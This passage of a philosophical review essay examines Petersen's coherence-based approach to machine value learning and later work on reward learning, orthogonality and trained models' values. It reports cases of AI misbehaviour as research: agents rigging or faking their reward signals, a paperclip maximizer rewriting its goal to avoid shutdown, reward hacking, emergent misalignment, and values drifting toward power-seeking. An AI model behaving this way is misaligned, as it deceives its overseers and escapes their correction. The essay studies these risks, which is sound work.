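In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied the incentive over a series of actions. They call a learning process riggable if the agent can push it, on average, toward one goal or another. In one experiment, a simulated child could earn a reward of 10 as a banker or 1 as a doctor, and both parents would say "doctor" if asked. Until it asked, the child treated the two careers as equally likely to be the right one. It learned to choose banking without ever asking, which was worth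 4.9 by its own estimate and −0.1 by the correct standard.

Armstrong and colleagues also vary the envelope example. A machine that has to realize the values someone put in the envelope an hour ago cannot change them, but if the values are the ones that will be there an hour from now, it can write its own. The goal is safe again if it is whatever someone *would* have written by then had nobody switched the machine on. The drawback is that people cannot correct the goal while the machine is running, because a process that they can modify as it runs is almost certainly riggable.

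This is awkward for Petersen's design. The machine with the original envelope has a criterion that its actions cannot affect, but a coherence reasoner can revise any belief or goal, and its actions help determine what it will later believe. Petersen warns about thinkful wishing but offers no remedy of his own.

### Many signals, one goal

Even if a machine learns honestly, its designers need to know what it has learned to want. Petersen approaches this problem through an old puzzle in which a frog shoots out its tongue at a small, dark, moving thing and swallows a metal ball. The frog may have mistaken the ball for a fly, or it may have thought only "small dark flying thing", in which case it was right.

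The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubts that there is a definite answer, but argues that richer connections to the world leave fewer possible answers. If the frog's tongue also needed a signal from an infrared sensor, "dark moving spot" would no longer explain the snap, but "warm dark moving spot" might. If the frog had a keen sense of smell, remembered what it had eaten, and moved to another pond whenever people threw metal balls at it, it would be much more natural to say that it was after flies.

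Petersen applies this to goals. If a machine is rewarded for camera images of paperclips, its goal could be paperclips or just the images. If the reward also requires the feel of wire passing through its intake and the sound of clips landing on the pile, it becomes more plausible that its goal is paperclips. Petersen proposes giving a machine many simple final goals of this kind and letting coherence reasoning blend them into one complex goal. He calls such a machine a miktotelic agent, from the Greek for "blended" and "goal".

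A single signal would be a disastrous way to teach a machine to value human happiness. A machine that only wanted to see smiles might, as Yudkowsky warned, fill space with microscopic smiley faces. Petersen would add many other signals, including laughter, people's own reports of being happy, contented sighs, certain brain scans and an absence of coercion, along with rules for combining them. A machine trying to satisfy all of them might start to theorize about how to balance them, and arrive at the idea that one mysterious thing underlies most of them. Petersen writes that it "may be (may be)" forced to do so.

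Petersen's precedent is evolution, which led people to reproduce by making them enjoy food, sex and caring for children. As he partly admits, this precedent is also evidence against his proposal, because people invented contraception and many pursue happiness in ways that leave no descendants.

To show what blending involves, Petersen tells a story about Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Columbia who had an offer from Harvard. A colleague suggested that Raiffa apply his own theories to the choice, and he supposedly answered, "Come on, Ernest. This is serious." In fact Raiffa and his wife did score the options on ten objectives. Petersen invents scores for three:

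| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Plain sum | Weights 5, 3, 2 | Weights 3, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 19 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 20 | 61 | 69 |

Columbia has a slightly higher unweighted total, but Harvard scores higher on two of the three objectives. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, Harvard gets 5 × 7 + 3 × 8 + 2 × 4 = 67 and beats Columbia's 61, while weights of 3, 3 and 4 favor Columbia. Harvard leads by 2 points on research and 2 on comfort but trails by 5 on culture, so it wins only if culture gets less than 2/7 of the total weight, and the scores do not determine how much weight culture gets.

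Petersen thinks that people agonize over such choices because they believe one combination really would be better for them but don't know which. He takes this as a sign that the simple values make up some further value, like happiness. But people might agonize just as much if there were no right answer. Raiffa and his wife "tested" their decision by nearly committing to it and seeing how they slept for a week, which would reveal a preference whether or not there was a right answer.

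A miktotelic agent need not combine its signals using simple weights. Petersen imagines rules that, for instance, penalize the agent heavily if one signal stays too low for too long. The best policy then becomes very hard to calculate, and he says this makes the blended value mysterious enough that the agent needs to learn it. This step is doubtful, because a chess program can have great difficulty choosing a move even though it has an exact definition of winning. Similarly, a machine could know its blending formula exactly and have trouble only with maximizing it. It would then have no reason to look for an underlying value and a strong reason to fake all the signals together. Extra signals make faking harder, but a machine that can feed images into its own camera circuits can probably fake sounds too.

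The same issue came up in the comments on an Alignment Forum essay by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, who favor giving machines several objectives but do not discuss Petersen. One commenter said that if a formula turns the objectives into a single number, the machine has one complicated objective. The commenter still saw advantages in keeping the objectives separate, because people can inspect them and change the formula while the machine is running. Changing the formula would help designers who had combined the objectives badly, but that kind of access also makes a learning process riggable.

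Smith and colleagues argue that each objective can guard against the excesses of the others. For example, a machine whose only objective was to make people happy might keep them comfortable but confined, unless it also had the objective of keeping them free. They also acknowledge three problems with their approach. Nobody knows how to weight the objectives so that one does not overwhelm the rest, and adding objectives may make the machine harder to predict. A machine with conflicting objectives may also have an incentive to delete some of them, which would be an extreme case of thinkful wishing.

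### Which values to start from

The remaining problem is what to put into the blend. Petersen observes that philosophers disagree about what is right but broadly agree on a method for working it out: wide reflective equilibrium, a form of Rawls's method in which people also adjust their background theories. Petersen suggests giving a machine basic likes and dislikes that correspond to human moral judgments and letting it apply this method. It might start with an aversion to all violence and conclude, from principles drawn from its other aversions, that some violence is justified. A superintelligence should be very good at this, and might reach values that people would recognize as more coherent than their own.

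Petersen calls the most obvious difficulty the recipe problem. Nobody knows which simple values, in what proportions, would combine into a friendly goal. Cooks can reconstruct a complicated recipe by trial and error, but after a first error with a superintelligence, there would likely be no chance to try again. The problem seems more serious than his brief treatment suggests, because his design replaces the hard task of defining happiness with the hard task of choosing the signals and the rules for combining them. As Raiffa's scores show, a modest change in weights can reverse the result.

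Petersen also does not settle when a set of signals really reflects one underlying phenomenon. The best single explanation of smiles, laughter and contented sighs might be a brain state that a drug could produce. If so, a machine that theorized perfectly would drug people, unless other signals counted heavily enough against doing so.

An argument by Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, challenges the assumption that the blend should produce a single ranking at all. Eckersley does not mention Petersen, but Petersen does hold that the simple goals must in some sense reduce to one measure of overall preference. Eckersley draws on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about comparing populations. One of them involves four populations:

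- P1: a population of people with excellent lives.
- P2: the same people, slightly better off, plus a vast crowd whose lives are barely worth living.
- P3: as many people as in P2, all equally well off, with lives only a little better than the crowd's.
- P4: as many people again, each slightly happier than anyone in P3, but still with lives barely worth living.

P2 seems no worse than P1, since everyone in P1 gains and the newcomers have lives worth living. P3 seems at least as good as P2, because everyone is equal and the newcomers are better off. P4 is clearly better than P3. But most people also think that some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population, however large, with lives barely worth living, which makes P1 at least as good as P4. These four judgments form a cycle, so no scoring rule can satisfy them all.

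Eckersley argues that learning the scores from people does not help, because the people who train the machine will make the same circular judgments, and any complete ranking it learns must violate at least one of them. Eckersley proposes building uncertainty into the objective. The machine could treat some outcomes as incomparable. At least two of the four comparisons must then be left undecided, since any three would settle the fourth. Or the machine could assign probabilities to different rankings. Because every ranking violates at least one judgment, the four probabilities of violation must add up to at least 1, so at least one of them must be 1/4 or more. When no action is clearly best, the machine could ask a person.

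AI-VL would not meet this standard, even though it is uncertain about its utility function. It averages the candidate functions into one score for each world, and those scores rank every pair of worlds. A miktotelic agent with a single overall reward has the same problem.

Petersen could reply that reflective equilibrium allows people to give up a judgment that conflicts with enough others, so a coherent machine would drop one of the four. Some philosophers do this by accepting that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a small happy one. Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build any such choice into a machine while people disagree so much about which judgment to drop. That seems right for a machine that gets only one trial, though the machine would then need help with some of the hardest decisions. Eckersley also conjectures that a powerful machine with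 uncertain objectives would leave other agents their power unless those agents threatened a wide range of its objectives.

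## 2021 to 2026: replies about changing goals, and evidence from trained models

Philosophers have said little in print about either of Petersen's chapters, and he has not published an obvious sequel. His publication list at Niagara University includes later work on patterns, explanation and a "hivemind society", but no later title about value learning.

Symons, in *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, reviews the volume that contains the 2020 chapter and mentions Petersen twice. Symons agrees with him that a description of how people in some time and place tend to act cannot settle how a machine should act. Symons also says, without argument, that it is unclear how a machine learning model could "grasp ultimate values". Petersen could reply that the machine only has to behave as if it had the values. But the doubt is reasonable as an engineering question,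 since Petersen calls the proposal "just the barest outline" and does not explain how to train a coherence reasoner.

Symons also argues that anyone who lets a model learn about sex from pornography sites, or about race from extremist forums, has already made a moral decision. This bears on Petersen's recipe problem, because someone must use ethical judgment to choose the starting material before the machine can contribute any.

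Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites the 2020 chapter while defending the orthogonality thesis. Dung argues that a superintelligence could be fully able to reconsider its goal and still have no motive to change it, because a machine that stops wanting paperclips will probably end up with fewer of them. Dung credits this point to Petersen, but it is Bostrom's goal-content integrity, which Petersen discussed in 2017. The 2020 chapter tries to solve a related puzzle, Hume's dilemma. Dung's citation doesn't convey that the chapter is mostly about how a machine could learn a final goal.

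### Would a superintelligence reconsider its goal?

Dung was contributing to a wider dispute whose other main participants do not discuss Petersen. It began with Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They reconstruct the usual case for existential risk from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept both premises but think that "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first it means general intelligence, the kind humans have but at a higher level, and humans can ask whether their goals are worth having. In the second it means only skill at reaching a given goal.

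Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A chess program, they argue, becomes dangerous only if it stops thinking purely about chess moves and notices, for example, that it needs electricity. They ask why a machine that can widen its view that far would not also wonder whether winning at chess matters. It would be strange if a superhuman Go program could work out that it cannot win while switched off, but could not arrive at the thought that keeping a promise is better than breaking it.

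Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program can consider whether keeping a promise is better when everything else is equal, but will conclude that it is not. Intelligent agents can likewise consider whether the moon is made of green cheese. To an agent that wants only to win at Go, "better" means "leads to more wins", and keeping a promise is not better in that sense.

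The same reasoning applies when a paperclip maximizer wonders whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a criterion for comparing the two goals, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not see past this. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must never have been simply to make paperclips, but something like making paperclips until it found something worthier. Häggström admits that this answer has "a bit of circularity to it", because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. They might not be if there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and then act on, though he is skeptical of that.

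Häggström's reply to Müller and Cannon is a good one if the goal is definite, but Petersen denies that a complex goal starts out definite. Suppose the maximizer is deciding whether tiny, useless clips count as paperclips. It will make a trillion tiny clips if it adopts a loose definition that includes them, or a billion usable clips if it adopts a strict one that doesn't. Each definition yields more paperclips by its own count, since the tiny clips count only under the loose one. The machine therefore can't use Häggström's criterion to choose between them and has to decide some other way. It could use Petersen's coherence reasoning, but it might still not settle on the definition people wanted. Häggström's reply applies in full to the simple goals that Petersen concedes would not need learning.

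Dung's main argument separates moral understanding from moral motivation. The philosopher Peter Railton had suggested that learning to respond to the world's ethical features and to its other features may depend on each other, so that removing a machine's moral sensitivity would damage its general intelligence. Dung answers that the orthogonality thesis concerns goals, not moral reasoning, and that a superintelligence could write excellent ethics papers without caring what it ought to do.

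Some philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must have some motivation to avoid it. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 41% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned toward a view of this kind, and about 45% toward the opposite one. Dung grants the strong form of the view but argues that it still offers no protection. If a machine says "killing is wrong" and then turns everyone into paperclips, the view implies only that the machine was not making a genuine moral judgment.

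Petersen's 2017 forecast is that a machine with an unsettled goal will build that goal partly out of other people's goals, so that what it learns becomes part of what it wants. The forecast therefore does not require moral knowledge to motivate by itself. Dung's distinction is still a problem for the step from the makers' goals to the machine's, because a machine can understand exactly what its makers intended without giving their intentions any weight. Similarly, a coherent Caligula could know all about ethics without being motivated by it.

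Dung also points to reinforcement learning, in which designers can train a system to excel at almost any reward function, including silly ones. Some game-playing agents have learned to circle forever because it earns points. In these systems the reward fixes the goal, however skilled the system becomes. Dung makes an exception for the kind of inverse reinforcement learning that Stuart Russell proposed, and inverse reinforcement learning is one of Petersen's two examples of coherence reasoning. Dung also leaves open whether training on just any reward could produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence. Petersen guessed in 2017 that it might not.

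Agents can also have reasons to change their final goals without learning anything. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine a paperclip maximizer whose programmers are likely to switch it off. If it promised to respect their wishes, they would expect it to break the promise once it was safe. It rewrites its goal to give their wishes equal weight with paperclips because it expects to make more paperclips that way. In Häggström's version, a stronger machine threatens to smash the maximizer unless it switches to preserving ecosystems, and offers a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it obeys. In both cases the maximizer accepts a new goal as a bargain that serves its old one, without finding out that the old one was mistaken. Bostrom and Petersen worry about an agent much more powerful than everyone around it,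 which would have no need to bargain.

Häggström ends with a picture, suggested by Armstrong, in which a machine's goal is a point that moves through the space of possible goals as the machine reflects. The point could come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if there is a moral truth that every intelligent agent must follow. There could also be an intermediate number of resting places, each reached from its own region of starting points. In these terms, Petersen predicts in his 2017 chapter that most vague, complex starting goals lead to an ethical resting place. In his 2020 chapter, he makes no such prediction and instead looks for a starting point that leads somewhere good.

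### Can simplicity pick out the right values?

Both of Petersen's chapters use Thagard and Verbeurgt's account of coherence, but in a footnote to each he says that he now leans toward an alternative and cites Peter Grünwald's book on minimum description length. According to this principle, the best hypothesis $H$ about some data $D$ is the one that allows the shortest total description:

$$\text{total length} = L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

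The first term is the length of the hypothesis, and the second is the length of anything else needed to describe the data, such as a list of exceptions.

Suppose a machine is looking for a rule behind a set of human moral judgments. The numbers here are invented, and length is measured in bits. "Keep people smiling" is a short rule, but it gets one judgment in five wrong, and each exception takes 6 bits to record. "Help people live as they want to" is longer but fits every judgment.

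| Rule | Length of rule | Total with 10 judgments | Total with 100 judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep people smiling | 20 | 20 + 2 × 6 = 32 | 20 + 20 × 6 = 140 |
| Help people live as they want to | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The machine chooses the bad rule when given ten judgments and the good one when given a hundred. A preference for simplicity can therefore lead it to the good rule, provided that it sees enough cases in which the two rules disagree.

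More data does not always help, however. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied how a machine could infer people's values from their behavior. Behavior results from what someone wants together with how they go about getting it, and different combinations can produce the same behavior. Take a smoker who says she wants to quit and keeps buying cigarettes. She may want to be healthy and give in to cravings. But her behavior also fits three absurd explanations:

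- She wants to do exactly what she does, and plans perfectly.
- She wants the exact opposite, and always chooses the worst available means.
- She wants nothing at all, and simply behaves this way.

These explanations fit everything she will ever do, so further observation cannot rule them out. Simplicity cannot rule them out either, because each is just a description of her behavior plus a short fixed phrase. No complete explanation can be much shorter than that, since her behavior can be worked out from it. The sensible explanation will probably be longer, because it also contains information about which of her actions are mistakes.

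To choose the sensible explanation, a machine needs assumptions that are not in the data. It might assume that people's calm statements are better evidence of their values than what they do during a craving, or that regret usually indicates a mistake. Petersen supplies part of what is needed when he says that the machine should give "defeasible" weight to people's coaching and self-reports, but he does not say how much weight or what should override it.

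The proof is a serious problem for inverse reinforcement learning, but less so for a miktotelic agent, whose designers specify which signals are likes and which are dislikes. The agent doesn't have to infer whether laughter is something to avoid. It could still learn the goal "keep people smiling" if its signals rarely distinguish smiling from living well.

### When a machine mistakes a means for an end

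People's choices also reflect both what they want for its own sake and what they think will lead to it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. A helpful assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes the taste, but look for healthier ice cream if she is only thinking of her health. Common methods of learning a reward from human choices do not distinguish the two cases, so they can assign a high reward to a situation that is merely promising.

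Marklund and colleagues use an example with three states to show how much damage this can do. A machine waits in a common state, where its reward is 0. From there it can reach a milestone, where the reward is $-1$, and then a goal, where the reward is a large number $M$. After the goal it returns to the common state, where each attempt to leave has only a small chance $\epsilon$ of success. It can also stay at the milestone forever.

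For example, if $M$ is 100 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, a full round takes 102 steps on average: 100 in the common state, one at the milestone and one at the goal. Suppose the machine has learned the right rewards except that it assigns a reward of 5 to the milestone.

| Policy | True average reward per step | Average by the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going round | (−1 + 100) / 102 ≈ 0.97 | (5 + 100) / 102 ≈ 1.03 |
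| Stay at the milestone | −1 | 5 |

The machine stays at the milestone and gets the worst average the example allows, although it values the goal twenty times as highly. Any learned reward above about 1 for the milestone would have the same effect. Marklund and colleagues prove that any confusion between reward and promise, however slight, will make a machine that maximizes the learned reward do this when $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough. They also prove that if people compare single steps and judge each by where it leads, a standard learning method recovers only how promising each state is.

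Something similar happened in an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent with a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. It learns that getting a patient to resist washing for one minute is good, and it repeats that exercise indefinitely because a cured patient would leave and the rewards would stop. Marklund and colleagues do not measure how often real environments have the features that make the mistake so harmful.

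This is awkward for Petersen, who argued in 2017 that there is no sharp line between working out one's final ends and finding means to a vaguer end. The result in the three-state example depends on that line. Petersen could answer that an instrumental goal is also a hypothesis, like the animal's goal of gathering purple berries, and that a coherence reasoner would drop the milestone once it understood why people valued it. The machine in the proof cannot do this because its learned reward is fixed. But Petersen's blend also starts from basic rewards, and if the designers include a milestone among them, a machine that maximizes the blended reward could get stuck in the same way.

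### What trained models value

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for coherence in language models. They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and tested whether a single set of scores could account for each model's choices. Such scores fit the choices of more capable models better, and those models also produced fewer cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The scores were often objectionable. GPT-4o's scores placed lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan.

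The study is some evidence that consistent preferences need not be good ones, but it is a limited test of Petersen's forecast. A forced choice between two outcomes cannot record indifference, so it may produce a ranking from a model that would call the lives equal if it could. Petersen's coherence also covers much more than consistent choices. A model that ranks lives by country and also says that all lives matter equally is incoherent in his sense, even if its choices fit a single scale. To test Petersen's idea, researchers would have to show a model this conflict, let it reconsider, and see whether it changed its ranking or its claim that all lives matter equally.

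Betley and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that a model's values can shift together. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplies insecure code without mentioning the flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the trained model's answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The training did not have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

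That comparison suggests the model learned something about the assistant's character or intentions, not just a habit of writing bad code. Petersen hopes a miktotelic agent will similarly find one thing underlying smiles, laughter and contented sighs, but here the common factor was something like ill will. The experiment does not show what a model would do if it reasoned about its own goals, because the change came from training and nobody asked the model to weigh its new values against its old ones.

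Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, is more hopeful, and argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models because they absorb human values along with human knowledge from human writing. On this view, an intelligence without values would be helpless, since it would have far too many possibilities to consider and no way to tell which were relevant. This resembles Petersen's 2017 suggestion that a superintelligence might be unable to have a truly simple goal.

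However, human writing contains cruelty as well as kindness, and a model can use values to judge what is relevant without acting on the best of them. For instance, a model could call a cyberattack harmful when asked about it and still carry one out to finish a task. Dung's distinction between understanding and motivation allows for this.

### Ngo's value systematization

The AI researcher Richard Ngo describes a process much like Petersen's blending in *Value systematization*, an essay that does not discuss Petersen. In this process, an agent learns to treat its existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Utilitarians do this when they start from ordinary moral intuitions and end up caring mainly about total welfare. Ngo thinks machines could come to want power this way. He thinks the process is driven by simplicity and by a "conservatism" that favors keeping the values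 one already has. These correspond roughly to the two terms in the description-length formula, since a short rule is simple and a rule with few exceptions preserves most earlier judgments.

Ngo expects the values of early general AI systems to be broadly acceptable, because people will mostly reward obedience, honesty and the like. People will also reward some bad traits by mistake, such as seeming trustworthy without being so. The danger comes when the system looks for something that unites its values. Ngo gives several possible results, good and bad:

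| Starting values | Broader value |
|---|---|
| Obedience and human morality | Doing what the human would have wanted in an idealized setting |
| Human morality and coordinating with other AIs | Benevolence toward other agents |
| Emotional connection with humans, or appearing trustworthy | Gaining influence over humans |
| Curiosity, access to tools, or stockpiling resources | Gaining power over the world |

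The first result is close to Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which Petersen compared to his own ethical machine in 2017. The last is close to the outcome Bostrom fears. Ngo offers conjectures rather than experiments, but they challenge Petersen's 2017 forecast because the same search for unity could lead to either result, and Petersen needs a reason to expect the good one.

Petersen already accepted in 2020 that the starting values matter. Ngo adds that designers may have trouble checking how the values will develop. A system might not systematize its values until it meets a new situation, much as a politician who sincerely promises to govern well may not think seriously about what to do with power until after winning. In that case, tests done beforehand would reveal only the old, acceptable values.

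Conservatism offers some protection, because an agent that gives weight to its present values would not want to drift toward something as alien as filling the universe with paperclips. Ngo thinks early general AI systems may be more conservative than people, since artificial networks have more capacity than brains and less need to simplify. But a conservative agent would also keep any bad values it started with.

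Ngo also describes how an agent could lose a value altogether. If one broad value absorbs all of an agent's values except one, the remaining value becomes disproportionately hard to keep, and further training may discard it. For example, a machine could fit all of Petersen's signals for happiness except the absence of coercion under "produce this brain state", and might then stop valuing the absence of coercion.
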